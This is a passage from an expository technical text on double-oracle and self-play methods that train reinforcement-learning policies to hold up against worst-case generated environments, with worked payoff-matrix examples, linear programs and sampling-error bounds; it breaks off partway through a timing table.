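# Double-oracle and self-play methods for policies that hold up in worst-case generated environments

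## Policies, environments and the worst case

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in a simulated task, collects rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. The tasks it faces after training are rarely the ones it trained on. For example, the designers of a navigation robot can write a map generator, a program that produces a new random maze each time it runs, and train the robot in as many mazes as they can. The robot must then find its way through mazes that the generator has not yet produced. Double-oracle and self-play methods treat this as a contest in which one player picks the robot's behaviour and the other picks the maze. The aim is to find behaviour that holds up against the worst maze the second player can find.

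Jestel, Bach and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Specialization*, measured how much the choice of training maps matters. They built four map generators for a simulated robot with a laser range finder. The first scatters obstacles over open ground, the second draws corridor mazes, the third joins random points by irregular passages, and the fourth assembles tiles into warehouses, caverns and labyrinths. They trained one specialist policy per generator and a fifth policy on all four, then tested each on 1,000 maps from every generator. The specialist for open ground reached its goal on 99.5% of open maps but only 3.3% of mazes, and in nearly all the other mazes it collided with a wall. The policy trained on all four generators had an average success rate of 91.5%, but it still failed in almost a quarter of the mazes, mostly by running out of time.

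### Basic terms

An environment, or level, is one specific task setting, such as a maze with its start and goal. It determines what the agent can observe, what each action does and which outcomes earn reward. A policy is a rule for choosing the agent's actions based on what it has observed. The rule may use only the current observation or earlier ones too, and its choices may be random.

One run from start to finish is an episode, and the return is the total reward over the episode. In the maze task of *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the agent receives +1 for reaching the goal and −0.1 for every other move, and the episode stops after 200 moves. An agent that arrives on its sixth move has a return of 0.5; one that never arrives has −20. Many researchers also discount later rewards, multiplying them by a factor γ below 1 for each step of delay.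 Others report only the success rate, a number between 0 and 1. Because both the policy and the environment can involve chance, the quantity of interest is the expected return, $U(\pi,\theta)$, of policy $\pi$ in environment $\theta$. The policy player wants it high. (Control theorists often minimise a cost instead, which is the same problem with the sign reversed.)

Someone must also choose the space of allowed environments, $\Theta$. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) describes this space through free parameters. The designer supplies a navigation task but leaves the positions of the obstacles open, and every setting of those positions yields one environment. Jestel and colleagues' generators also use parameters, with numeric ranges such as a side length of 10 to 20 metres and, for mazes, gaps of 0.5 to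 1.25 metres. In *COvolve* (Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues, 2026), a language model instead writes each environment as a Python program, so $\Theta$ contains whatever the model can write within the rules of the task. A space of programs is harder to sample evenly than a set of numeric ranges, because nobody can list the programs and they have no obvious even distribution. But it can include kinds of difficulty for which no designer thought to provide a parameter.

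### Three aims

The commonest aim is a good average. The designer picks a probability distribution $\rho$ over environments and looks for

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\rho}\,[\,U(\pi,\theta)\,].$$

Roboticists call this domain randomisation. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, used it to train an object detector on simulated images with random, unrealistic textures, and the detector located objects in real images to within 1.5 centimetres. They reasoned that, with enough variety in the simulator, the real world may look like one more variation. Users now also vary mass, friction, motor strength, sensor noise and delays. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) applies the idea to language-model agents that call software tools, varying text noise, interface failures and irrelevant tools.

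Domain randomization often works. In *GzDRL* (2026), a simulated quadrotor balances an inverted pendulum. Randomly scaling its mass, inertia and motor response times by factors between 0.9 and 1.1 during training raised its average reward in 1,000 varied test episodes from about 440 to 643, though rewards varied widely within each group. In *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) modelled the practice as maximising average return over simulators drawn uniformly at random. They proved that, under certain conditions, the loss relative to the best policy for the real environment grows more slowly than the length of the task. The proof assumes that the real environment is one of the simulators, and it relies on policies with memory, which can identify their environment and adapt to it.

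Good average performance does not guarantee good performance on a specific hard configuration, however, as Dennis and colleagues point out. If one maze in a hundred contains a long dead end and a policy fails in every such maze, its average success rate drops by at most one percentage point, so training on the average does little to fix the problem. Dennis and colleagues add that obstacles dropped at random seldom line up into walls, so the hard configurations may hardly appear. Widening the distribution is only a partial answer. *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a wider distribution covers larger modelling errors but makes learning harder and may make the policy more cautious. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that this caution can persist even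 on the robot the designers had in mind. In some cases, no choice of distribution helps. *SPiDR* (2025) constructs one in which every simulator is arbitrarily close to reality, yet the policy with the best average return always picks an action that breaks a safety limit in the real environment.

The second aim replaces the average by a minimum. Let $E=\{\theta_1,\dots,\theta_n\}$ be a fixed, finite list of environments, and look for

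$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\theta\in E}\ U(\pi,\theta).$$

The inner minimum scores each policy by the environment in which it does worst, and the outer maximum selects the policy with the best such score. How often an environment occurs no longer matters; a maze that turns up once in a million draws counts as much as any other if it is on the list. Hu, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Sim-to-real Transfer in Continuous Domain with Partial Observations*, recommend worst-case training where domain randomisation performs badly. They argue that when the parameters are continuous, random draws will rarely land close to the real system, and Chen and colleagues' guarantee for infinite families of simulators requires draws that do. Hu and colleagues' own guarantee still needs the real system to be in the set, and their adversary maximises regret, the gap between the policy's cost and the best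 achievable cost, instead of the cost itself.

The third aim has the same formula with $\Theta$ in place of $E$, so the worst case is taken over everything the generator can produce. This is what the robot's designer wants, but Sygkounas and colleagues call it computationally intractable to solve exactly. Since $E$ is part of $\Theta$, the minimum over $\Theta$ can be no higher than the minimum over $E$. A guarantee over the list is therefore an optimistic estimate of the guarantee over the space, and it is more optimistic the worse the list covers the bad cases. If $\Theta$ includes a maze with a walled-off goal, every policy has a worst-case success rate of zero, and the objective cannot be used to separate good policies from useless ones. Dennis and colleagues point out that an adversary rewarded for minimising return has an incentive to build such mazes.

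Decision theorists knew these rules long before researchers used them to train robots. Dennis and colleagues match domain randomisation to Laplace's principle of insufficient reason, which treats unknown cases as equally likely, and worst-case training to Wald's maximin rule.

### The game and its equilibrium

A game is zero-sum when one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. In this case the policy player receives the return and the environment player receives its negative. If both have finite lists of options, a single table describes the game, with a row for each policy, a column for each environment and the return in each cell. This is the payoff matrix. The success rates of Jestel and colleagues' four specialists make a small one, provided one treats each generator as a single environment. (Each is really a family of maps, so the cells, in per cent, are themselves averages.)

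| Policy's training maps | Open ground | Mazes | Passages | Tiles | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open ground | 99.5 | 3.3 | 49.6 | 50.5 | 3.3 |
| Mazes | 84.6 | 75.1 | 65.5 | 41.9 | 41.9 |
| Passages | 93.6 | 50.9 | 96.9 | 80.4 | 50.9 |
| Tiles | 98.7 | 58.9 | 93.5 | 93.4 | 58.9 |

If the policy player must commit to one row first, its best choice is the tile specialist, which guarantees 58.9% because the environment player will answer with mazes. If the environment player must commit first, it also chooses mazes, and the policy player answers with the maze specialist and gets 75.1%, about 16 points more than when it commits first.

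The policy player can recover part of that by committing to probabilities. A mixed strategy, or mixture, is a probability distribution over a player's options, from which the player draws one. If the policy player draws the maze specialist with probability 0.51 and the tile specialist with probability 0.49, its expected success rate is 67.2% in both mazes and tile maps, and higher on the other two kinds. This raises the guarantee from 58.9% to 67.2% without any new training.

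This works because the two specialists are weak in different places and the environment player has to choose before it sees which one is drawn, so it cannot target that policy's weakness. If it could see the draw first, it would send the maze specialist to the tile maps and the tile specialist to the mazes, and the expected success rate would fall to about 50%, worse than the tile specialist achieves alone. The guarantee holds only on average over draws. In any one episode, the robot may be running the wrong specialist for the map.

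A best response is the option that does best against the opponent's fixed mixture. An equilibrium is a pair of mixtures that are best responses to each other, so neither player gains by changing strategy alone. In the example, the environment player's equilibrium mixture chooses mazes with probability 0.76 and tile maps with probability 0.24. The maze and tile specialists both score 67.2% against this mixture and the other two policies score less, so both specialists are best responses to it.

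It is no accident that both players arrive at the same number. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that this happens in every finite zero-sum game. In the form given by Etessami (2026), in *Algorithmic Game Theory and Applications*, the minimax theorem holds that for any payoff matrix $A$ of real numbers there is exactly one value $v^*$ with

$$\max_{x}\min_{y}\ x^{\top}\!A\,y \;=\; v^* \;=\; \min_{y}\max_{x}\ x^{\top}\!A\,y,$$

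where $x$ ranges over mixtures of rows and $y$ over mixtures of columns. The policy player has a mixture that earns at least $v^*$ in expectation against every column, and the environment player has one that holds every row to at most $v^*$. Once both sides may randomise, it no longer matters who commits first. That the left side cannot exceed the right is easy to see; the equality is the surprising part. Etessami derives it from the existence of an equilibrium: if each mixture is a best response to the other, no column can push the return below its equilibrium level and no row can lift it above. A linear program finds the mixtures. The theorem needs finite lists, though, and some games with infinitely many options have no such value at all.

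Exploitability measures how far a strategy falls short of this standard. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) defines it as how much more than the value of the game a fully rational opponent can gain against the strategy. When each is played alone, the tile specialist's exploitability is 8.3 points (67.2 minus 58.9) and the open-ground specialist's is 63.9. The equilibrium mixture's is zero. These figures hold only for the four kinds of map in the table, and adding a fifth could change all of them.

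A policy with zero exploitability gives up some reward when the opponent is not trying to win. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) describes this loss in games such as poker, where an equilibrium strategy earns less against a weak opponent than a best response would. Similarly, a warehouse operator whose floor plans all resemble the tile maps would get 67.2% from the mixture and 93.4% from the tile specialist. Training a better policy can also improve the worst case more than mixing specialists does. The policy that Jestel and colleagues trained on all four generators scores 76.7% in its worst column, nine points more than the best mixture.

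### Robust Markov decision processes

Operations researchers posed the same max-min problem decades earlier, with transition probabilities in place of the robot designer's mazes. A Markov decision process consists of states, actions, rewards and, for each state and action, the probabilities of the next state. In the robust version, the designer knows only that those probabilities lie in some uncertainty set, for instance within a margin of error around estimates from data. The policy maximises its discounted return against the worst member of the set, chosen by an adversary usually called "Nature". In *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Grand-Clément (2026) traces the model back to 1973 and gives a small example of how randomising and memory help. From a starting state, one of two actions leads to a good state with reward 1 and the other to a bad state with reward 0, after which the agent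 returns to the start. Nature chooses once which action is which. Always taking the same action guarantees only a return of 0. Tossing a coin at every visit guarantees an expected return of 2.37, half the maximum of 4.74, when the discount factor γ is 0.9. Tossing it only on the first visit, then keeping the action if it led to the good state and switching permanently if it didn't, guarantees 4.29.

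Grand-Clément shows that for general uncertainty sets, computing the worst-case return of even one given policy can be NP-hard, so an efficient method is unlikely to exist. The usual solution is to assume rectangularity, a condition that Iyengar (2005) built into robust dynamic programming. It lets Nature choose the probabilities out of each state independently of its choices elsewhere, so an exact step-by-step recursion can find the best policy. Nilim and El Ghaoui, in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, showed that such a recursion takes little more computation than the ordinary one when Nature may also change the probabilities from step to step. Mazes fit neither condition, because one layout determines the possible moves in every cell at once and the walls stay put for the whole episode. Forcing mazes into the rectangular form would mean letting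 the adversary move the walls as the robot approaches, which yields a valid but very pessimistic guarantee. Double-oracle methods keep the walls fixed and replace the exact recursion with a finite list of environments and a search for the next bad one.

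## Computing the mixture of policies and running it

Running every listed policy in every listed environment completes the payoff matrix, whose entry $m_{ij}$ is the expected return of policy $i$ in environment $j$. Both lists may grow later, but they are fixed for now, and the designer needs to know how often to draw each policy.

### The linear program

A mixture that draws policy $i$ with probability $p_i$ has an expected return of $\sum_i p_i m_{ij}$ in environment $j$. The designer wants the lowest of these returns to be as high as possible. A minimum is not a linear function of the probabilities, but one extra variable gets round this. Let $v$ be a level that the mixture must reach in every environment, and raise it as far as it will go. In the form given by von Stengel (2022), in *Zero-Sum Games and Linear Programming Duality*, the problem is

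$$\max_{p,\,v}\ v \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i p_i\, m_{ij} \ge v \ \text{ for every } j,\qquad \sum_i p_i = 1,\qquad p_i \ge 0.$$

This is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly even for large matrices. Sygkounas and colleagues, for example, use the open-source packages PuLP and CBC. Returns can be negative, because adding a constant to every entry raises $v$ by that constant and leaves the best probabilities unchanged.

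Every linear program has a partner, called its dual. Here the dual is the environment player's problem. It looks for probabilities $q_j$ over environments that hold every policy down to the lowest possible level $w$:

$$\min_{q,\,w}\ w \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_j m_{ij}\, q_j \le w \ \text{ for every } i,\qquad \sum_j q_j = 1,\qquad q_j \ge 0.$$

The duality theorem of linear programming guarantees that the best $v$ equals the best $w$, and von Stengel derives the minimax theorem from it. Most solvers return the dual variables along with the solution, so a single run gives both players' mixtures.

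Two policies and two environments are enough to follow the calculation by hand.

| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Policy 2 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Each with probability 1/2 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Policy 1 with 5/12, policy 2 with 7/12 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

If $p$ is the probability of policy 1, the expected return is $0.9p + 0.3(1-p) = 0.3 + 0.6p$ in environment 1 and $0.2p + 0.8(1-p) = 0.8 - 0.6p$ in environment 2. The first rises with $p$ and the second falls, so the lower of the two is highest where they are equal, at $p = 5/12$, where both are 0.55. The best single policy guarantees only 0.30. A uniform mixture guarantees 0.50, so in this example 0.20 of the gain comes from mixing at all and the other 0.05 from optimizing the weights.

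The dual solution shows that no mixture of the two policies has a worst-case return above 0.55. If the environment player picks each environment with probability 1/2, policy 1 has an expected return of (0.9 + 0.2)/2 = 0.55, and policy 2 has (0.3 + 0.8)/2 = 0.55. Every mixture therefore averages 0.55 over the two environments, and its return in the worse one can't be above that average.

The dual probabilities also show where better performance would raise the value of the game. If every policy gained 0.02 in environment 1, the value would rise by 0.01, to 0.56, because environment 1 has probability 1/2. Gains in an environment with probability zero, such as open ground in the robot example, would not raise the value at all.

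Brice, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives*, prove that with $n$ possible environments, some optimal mixture uses at most $n$ deterministic policies, however many policies exist. They treat each policy as a point whose $n$ coordinates are its returns in the $n$ environments. A mixture is a weighted average of such points, and Carathéodory's theorem limits how many points the average needs. By the same argument, a designer with fifty policies and ten environments needs to keep at most ten of the policies to run an optimal mixture.

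### What the guarantee covers

The 0.55 is an average over draws of the policy, in whichever listed environment is worst for the mixture, as is the 67.2% for the robot's two specialists. In environment 2, the mixture runs policy 1 in five out of twelve episodes on average, and policy 1 succeeds there only 20% of the time.

How often the operator repeats the draw therefore has a large effect on how much the results vary. Suppose the robot faces environment 2 a thousand times. With a fresh draw before every episode, the operator can expect about 550 successes. Drawing once and keeping that policy for all thousand episodes gives the same expectation before the draw, but the actual number will be either about 200 or about 800.

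As before, the environment player must choose without seeing which policy is drawn. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Abate, Badings and colleagues, 2025) uses the same convention, in which the environment knows the agent's random policy but not the actions sampled from it. If the environment player does see the draw, the expected return falls to (5/12 × 0.2) + (7/12 × 0.3), or about 0.26, which is less than policy 2 guarantees alone. A tester can cause this by accident by fixing the random seed and then searching for bad mazes. The search then targets a single policy, so the reported failure rate is not the mixture's.

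The operator should draw one policy from the mixture at the start of each episode and follow it until the episode ends. Suppose a box stands in the middle of a corridor, and one policy passes it on the left while another passes it on the right. Either policy works, but a robot that draws again at every step may start left, turn back and drive into the box. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the single draw an external mixture and warns against confusing it with fresh randomisation at each point of the history.

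The same work shows that one policy with memory can reproduce an external mixture exactly. An observer who sees the states and actions, but not which policy was drawn, can calculate the probability that each policy is running. For example, if the robot moves left, the left-hand policy becomes more likely. A policy that chooses each action according to these updated probabilities behaves just like the mixture against any adversary that sees no more than the observer does. A mixture is therefore already a policy with memory, but it remembers only which policy was drawn, while memory can also hold evidence about the environment.

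### Mixtures and policies that adapt

McMahan, Gordon and Blum (2003), in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*, planned routes for a robot that must cross a mapped building without being seen. The adversary places cameras, which the robot cannot detect. The solution is a mixture of routes that depends on what they call the no-observation assumption. They consider this assumption reasonable when the agent can't observe the adversary's choice, or can observe it only when it is too late to respond, as when spotting a camera means the game is already lost. In other cases the mixture is suboptimal because it cannot include a plan to check whether a corridor is being watched before entering it. They accept this limitation because planning without observations takes polynomial time, whereas planning with them is a partially observable problem and much harder.

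The loss can be large. In Grand-Clément's coin-tossing example, the linear program puts equal weight on the two policies that never change their action. This mixture guarantees 2.37, while the policy that switches after a failed first choice guarantees 4.29. The switching policy loses only half of the first reward by not knowing the environment. Grand-Clément uses the example to prove that an optimal robust policy may have to depend on the history.

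Adaptation works best when environments are easy to tell apart and mistakes are reversible. Chen and colleagues make both conditions precise for a finite set of simulators. Suppose that for any two simulators there is some state and action whose outcome probabilities clearly differ. A policy can then visit those states, rule out simulators that don't fit what it sees, and follow the best policy for the one that remains. They use this strategy to prove that the policy with the best average return loses very little in any of the simulators, with a loss that grows only as $\log^3 H$, where $H$ is the task's length. Without clear differences, the loss grows roughly as $\sqrt{H}$, and no policy can avoid that in the worst case. Both results assume that the agent can get from any state to any other in a bounded expected time. If it can't, the loss may be proportional to $H$, because the agent might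 identify the simulator only by making a mistake it can't undo, such as driving off a ledge.

*Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs* (Galesloot, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2025) trains adaptive policies directly against the worst environment. In its smallest example, an agent crosses a windy grid with an obstacle in one of three places. The agent cannot see its own position, but it can tell whether the obstacle is in its row. A policy tuned to one obstacle position averages at least one collision per episode in at least one of the other two grids. Any mixture of the three tuned policies must give one of them a weight of at least 1/3, so in some grid the mixture averages at least 1/3 of a collision per episode. The adaptive policy, with only two memory states, keeps the probability of a collision to about 2% in all three grids.

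The advantage was smaller in their larger tests. On ten variants of a harder obstacle course, the adaptive policy had a worst-case return of −149, against −180 for the best policy tuned to a single variant. On two of their six benchmarks, the best tuned policy did 5 or 6% better than the adaptive one. None of their baselines was an equilibrium mixture of the tuned policies, so the larger tests don't show how much of the gap mixing would have closed.

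An agent that can observe its environment may still need to randomize, because it has to act before it knows which environment it is in. Brice and colleagues give an example with two environments, four actions and a single move. Two of the actions are each best in one environment, and an even mixture of them guarantees 0.5. The other two are best in neither, yet an even mixture of those guarantees 0.75. A designer who lists only policies trained for a single environment would miss the better pair, because the linear program can only mix policies on the list. Computing the best policy over all possible ways of observing and reacting would avoid this problem, but Brice and colleagues prove that this is PSPACE-complete for tasks of fixed length, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist.

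Engelen, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, propose an approach in between. They prepare a small set of memoryless policies in advance, and a simple rule picks among them during use, favouring those that have done well so far or have seldom been tried. In their example, an actuator has an unknown slip level $s$ between 0 and 1, and an operator who sets the calibration to $c$ succeeds with probability $1-(s-c)^2$. The best single setting, $c = 1/2$, can fall short of the best setting for the actual slip level by 1/4. With three settings to choose from, the worst shortfall is 1/16, and with five it is 1/64.

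Drawing the setting blindly would not help here, because every setting, and therefore every mixture, falls short by at least 1/4 when averaged over the two extreme slip levels, 0 and 1. All of the improvement comes from the selection. However, the figures of 1/16 and 1/64 apply only once the rule has found the best member. They leave out the earlier failures, which matter if the robot gets only a few episodes in each environment.

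A designer can combine mixing with adaptation. A row of the payoff matrix can be any policy, including one that observes and adapts, and the linear program is solved the same way. Mixing then hedges against whatever the adaptive policies fail to learn about the environment in time.

### Choosing among optimal mixtures

The linear program often has more than one solution. For example, if both policies above score 0.70 in a third environment, their best mixture still has a worst case of 0.55. A third policy that scores 0.55, 0.55 and 0.95 in the three environments has the same worst case, and so does any blend of it with that mixture. A solver may return any of these, although the third policy matches that mixture in the first two environments and scores much higher in the third.

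For such cases, Abate and colleagues recommend choosing a policy that is both optimal in the worst case and best-effort, meaning that no other policy strictly dominates it. One policy strictly dominates another if it does at least as well in every allowed environment and better in at least one. They argue that many environments aren't really adversaries, since the wind, for example, does not depend on how a drone flies. In their simplest example, one action is twice as likely as the other to reach a rewarding state, but in the worst case both probabilities are zero. Every policy is then optimal in the worst case, but only the one that always takes the better action is best-effort.

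They prove that such policies always exist in robust decision processes where the uncertainty is independent from state to state, and they compute them with little extra work. That condition isn't necessary for a finite payoff matrix. The designer solves the linear program once to get $v^*$, then solves a second one that maximises the average return across environments while keeping the return in every environment at or above $v^*$. Any mixture that strictly dominated the result would also meet this constraint and have a higher average, so the result must be best-effort. In the example, this selects the new policy, which averages 0.68 against 0.60 for the old mixture.

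One best-effort mixture may do better in environment 3 and another in environment 4. To choose between them, the designer has to decide how much weight to give each environment. This brings back some of the guesswork about probabilities that worst-case training was meant to avoid, but only in choosing among mixtures with the same guarantee.

### Noise in the payoff matrix

So far we have assumed that the entries are exact. In practice, each one is an average over a limited number of episodes, and the linear program does not account for sampling error. The maximisation favours policies that happened to do well in the sample, and the minimisation favours environments where they happened to do badly, so the computed value can be too high or too low.

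The damage has a simple limit. Suppose that every estimated entry is within $e$ of the truth. A mixture's return in an environment is a weighted average of entries, so it is off by at most $e$ as well, and so is the mixture's worst case. The value of the game therefore moves by at most $e$. Let $\hat p$ be the mixture computed from the estimates, $\hat v$ the estimated value and $v^*$ the true one. Then

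$$\min_j \sum_i \hat p_i\, m_{ij} \;\ge\; \hat v - e \;\ge\; v^* - 2e .$$

The computed mixture is thus within $2e$ of optimal. Areyan Viqueria, Cousins and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games*, prove a version of this bound for games with any number of players. Every equilibrium of the true game is a $2e$-equilibrium of the estimated game, meaning that no player can gain more than $2e$ by deviating. Every $2e$-equilibrium of the estimated game is in turn a $4e$-equilibrium of the true game.

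To find $e$, they follow what *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2024), a survey of the field, describes as the standard approach: bound the error of each entry, then correct for the number of entries. Hoeffding's inequality covers a single entry. If returns lie in a range of width $c$, the average of $m$ independent episodes misses the true mean by more than $e$ with probability at most $2\exp(-2me^2/c^2)$. The union bound then adds these probabilities over all $N$ entries. If the total may be at most $\delta$, the result is

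$$e = c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N/\delta)}{2m}}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad m = \frac{c^2 \ln(2N/\delta)}{2e^2}.$$

For a 10 by 10 matrix of success rates at 95% confidence, $c = 1$, $N = 100$ and $\delta = 0.05$, so the logarithm is $\ln 4000 \approx 8.29$.

| Episodes per entry | Error $e$ | Largest loss $2e$ | Episodes in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.204 | 0.407 | 10,000 |
| 400 | 0.102 | 0.204 | 40,000 |
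| 1,659 | 0.050 | 0.100 | 165,900 |
| 41,471 | 0.010 | 0.020 | 4,147,100 |

With 100 episodes per entry, the number Sygkounas and colleagues use, the formal guarantee is close to worthless because the mixture could still be 0.41 below optimal on a scale from 0 to 1. Halving the error takes four times as many episodes. The size of the matrix has much less effect on the number of episodes needed per entry. A 100 by 100 matrix needs 2,580 episodes per entry for an error of 0.05, only about 50% more than the smaller matrix, but it has 10,000 entries, so the total is nearly 26 million episodes.

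These figures are pessimistic because Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the returns, so it allows for more noise than most entries have. After 100 episodes, a success rate of 0.5 has a standard error of 0.05, while a success rate of 0.95 has one of about 0.02. In experiments on randomly generated games, Areyan Viqueria and colleagues found that the estimates were accurate more often than the theory predicted. They also tried a bound based on Rademacher averages, which can exploit correlations between entries, but they calculated that at 90% confidence it isn't tighter than Hoeffding's until a game has about 50 million entries.

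A designer can save more episodes by sampling some entries more than others. Areyan Viqueria and colleagues sample in rounds. After each round, they drop any strategy that another strategy beats against every opponent by more than the remaining error could explain, and they run later episodes only for the entries that are left. On the games they tested, this often reached the same accuracy as uniform sampling with far less data. Their union bound also holds when the errors in different entries are correlated, so the designer can run every policy on the same set of random seeds.

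Noise also affects the choice among optimal mixtures. Estimation error usually breaks exact ties, and a solver will pick a mixture that is ahead by 0.001 even when the entries are uncertain by 0.05. One remedy is to relax the constraint in the second linear program from $\hat v$ to $\hat v - 2e$, so that every mixture whose shortfall from $\hat v$ could be due to noise remains feasible.

Checking a finished mixture takes far fewer episodes than estimating the whole matrix accurately, because it needs only ten lower bounds instead of a hundred two-sided ones. The designer fixes the probabilities and runs the mixture on fresh episodes in each of the ten environments. By the same inequality, 1,060 episodes per environment give a worst-case figure that is at most 0.05 too high, with 95% confidence. That is 10,600 episodes in total, compared with 165,900 in the table, although the check doesn't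 measure how far the mixture is from the best one.

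## Adding policies and environments with the double-oracle loop

The linear program finds the best mixture for a given payoff matrix, but the matrix may lack a maze that would defeat this mixture or a policy that would improve it. The double-oracle loop finds missing mazes and policies by solving a small game, searching all the options for the best reply to each side's mixture, adding those replies to the game and solving it again. McMahan and colleagues introduced it for a robot that must cross a building watched by hidden cameras.

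### From one oracle to two

The planning problem involves robots that play laser tag. The map shows a hall at Carnegie Mellon University, with overturned tables and boxes as obstacles. It is divided into square cells, and the robot can move in 16 compass directions. A step to the next cell costs 1, plus between 10 and 20 more if the cell is in view of a camera, depending on the distance. Each camera placement therefore sets a cost for every move from every cell. In this game, the placement is the environment, and the return is the negative of the robot's total cost.

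A single linear program can describe the whole game, but it is huge. On the finest grid McMahan and colleagues used, which has 269 by 226 cells, one cost list has nearly a million entries. They avoided solving the program directly. Once the probabilities of the placements are fixed, averaging the cost lists gives an ordinary map with known costs, and Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm quickly finds the lowest-cost route. An oracle is any procedure that, like this one, takes the opponent's mixture and returns a best response.

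Their single-oracle algorithm keeps every camera placement in the game and grows only the list of routes:

1. Choose any probabilities over the placements, and start with an empty list of routes.
2. Find the cheapest route against those probabilities. If it is already on the list, stop.
3. Otherwise add it, solve the game between the listed routes and all the placements, and go back to step 2 with the new probabilities.

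This is a form of Benders decomposition, a technique from 1962 that splits a large linear program into a small master problem and an easier subproblem. It works well for one camera with a few dozen possible placements. But with two cameras and a hundred possible locations, there are 4,950 placements, and storing a cost list for each would take far too much memory.

The double-oracle algorithm grows both lists. It starts from one arbitrary policy and one arbitrary environment, and each pass has four steps:

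1. Solve the restricted game, in which both players may use only listed options. This gives a policy mixture $p$, an environment mixture $q$ and a value $v$.
2. Among all policies, find the one with the highest expected return against $q$.
3. Among all environments, find the one in which $p$ has the lowest expected return.
4. Add both to the lists. If both were already there, stop.

### Bounds and proof

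The two best responses also give bounds on the value $v^*$ of the full game:

$$\underline v=\min_{\theta}U(p,\theta)\;\le\; v^*\;\le\;\max_{\pi}U(\pi,q)=\overline v .$$

The mixture $p$ earns at least $\underline v$ in every environment, listed or not, so the best possible mixture guarantees at least that much. No policy earns more than $\overline v$ against $q$, so no mixture can guarantee more than that. The designer can stop once the gap $\overline v-\underline v$ is small enough, because the guarantee of $p$ is within that gap of the best possible.

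Neither bound is guaranteed to improve from one pass to the next. In *Robust Planning in Domains with Stochastic Outcomes, Adversaries, and Partial Observability*, McMahan (2006) therefore keeps the highest lower bound and the lowest upper bound found so far, along with the mixtures that produced them. On the camera problems, he stopped when the gap between the bounds fell to 0.005, a tiny fraction of the cost of one step.

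In a finite game, the loop always ends at an equilibrium. Every pass except the last adds at least one policy or environment, and there are only finitely many of each, so eventually both best responses are already on the lists. In the restricted game, every listed policy earns at most $v$ against $q$. The best policy against $q$ is on the list, so no policy earns more than $v$ against $q$. Similarly, $p$ earns at least $v$ in every listed environment, and its worst environment is on the list, so it earns at least $v$ in every environment. Because both bounds equal $v$, neither player can gain by deviating.

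This argument doesn't depend on the starting lists, so it also applies to *CAP-DO* (2026), a version of the loop that differs only in those lists. *CAP-DO* also shows that if the full game has $m$ policies and $n$ environments and the lists start with $m_0$ and $n_0$, the loop makes at most $(m-m_0)+(n-n_0)$ additions. The proof requires exact best responses. If the search misses the worst environment, the computed $\underline v$ is too high and the loop may stop too soon.

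### A run on a three-by-three game

This game adds a third policy and a third environment to the two-by-two example solved by hand earlier.

| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Policy 2 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Policy 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

Starting from policy 1 and environment 1, the loop takes five passes.

| Pass | Policies | Environments | Value $v$ | Lower bound | Upper bound | Added |
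|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.900 | 0.100 | 0.900 | Environment 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 1, 3 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.900 | Policy 3 |
| 3 | 1, 3 | 1, 3 | 0.633 | 0.400 | 0.633 | Environment 2 |
| 4 | 1, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.800 | Policy 2 |
| 5 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 0.524 | 0.524 | 0.524 | Nothing |

Adding environment 3 to the list lowers policy 1's worst listed score from 0.9 to 0.1. Adding policy 3 recovers most of that loss. On the third pass, the best mixture draws policy 1 with probability 1/3 and policy 3 with probability 2/3, and it earns 0.633 in both listed environments. It earns only (1/3 × 0.2) + (2/3 × 0.5) = 0.4 in environment 2, which is not on the list yet. A designer who stopped here and reported the worst listed case would overstate the guarantee by 0.233.

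Once environment 2 is on the list, any weight on policy 1 would lower the worst-case result, so the linear program puts all the weight on policy 3. For the environment player, any mixture of environments 1 and 2 is now optimal if environment 1 has a probability of at most 3/7. The table assumes that the solver returns environment 2 alone. Policy 2 earns 0.8 there, so the upper bound rises from 0.633 to 0.8. If the solver had given environment 1 a probability of 3/7, the upper bound would have fallen to 0.586. McMahan's rule is to keep the best bounds found so far, so the designer can ignore the looser bound of 0.8 and still know that $v^*$ lies between 0.5 and 0.633.

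The final mixture draws the three policies with probabilities of about 0.196, 0.275 and 0.529, and it earns 0.524 in every environment. The environment player's probabilities are about 0.471, 0.471 and 0.059.

Adding an environment can only lower the value of the restricted game and adding a policy can only raise it, so the sequence 0.9, 0.1, 0.633, 0.5, 0.524 has no trend to extrapolate. The loop made four additions, the most that the *CAP-DO* limit allows, so solving the full matrix with one linear program would have been faster. The method saves time only if most options are never added to the lists.

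### Timings and memory

In the camera game, most of them never did. McMahan and colleagues compared the loop with running CPLEX, a commercial solver, on the linear program for the whole game.

| Problem | Grid | Camera placements | Direct linear program | Double oracle | Passes |
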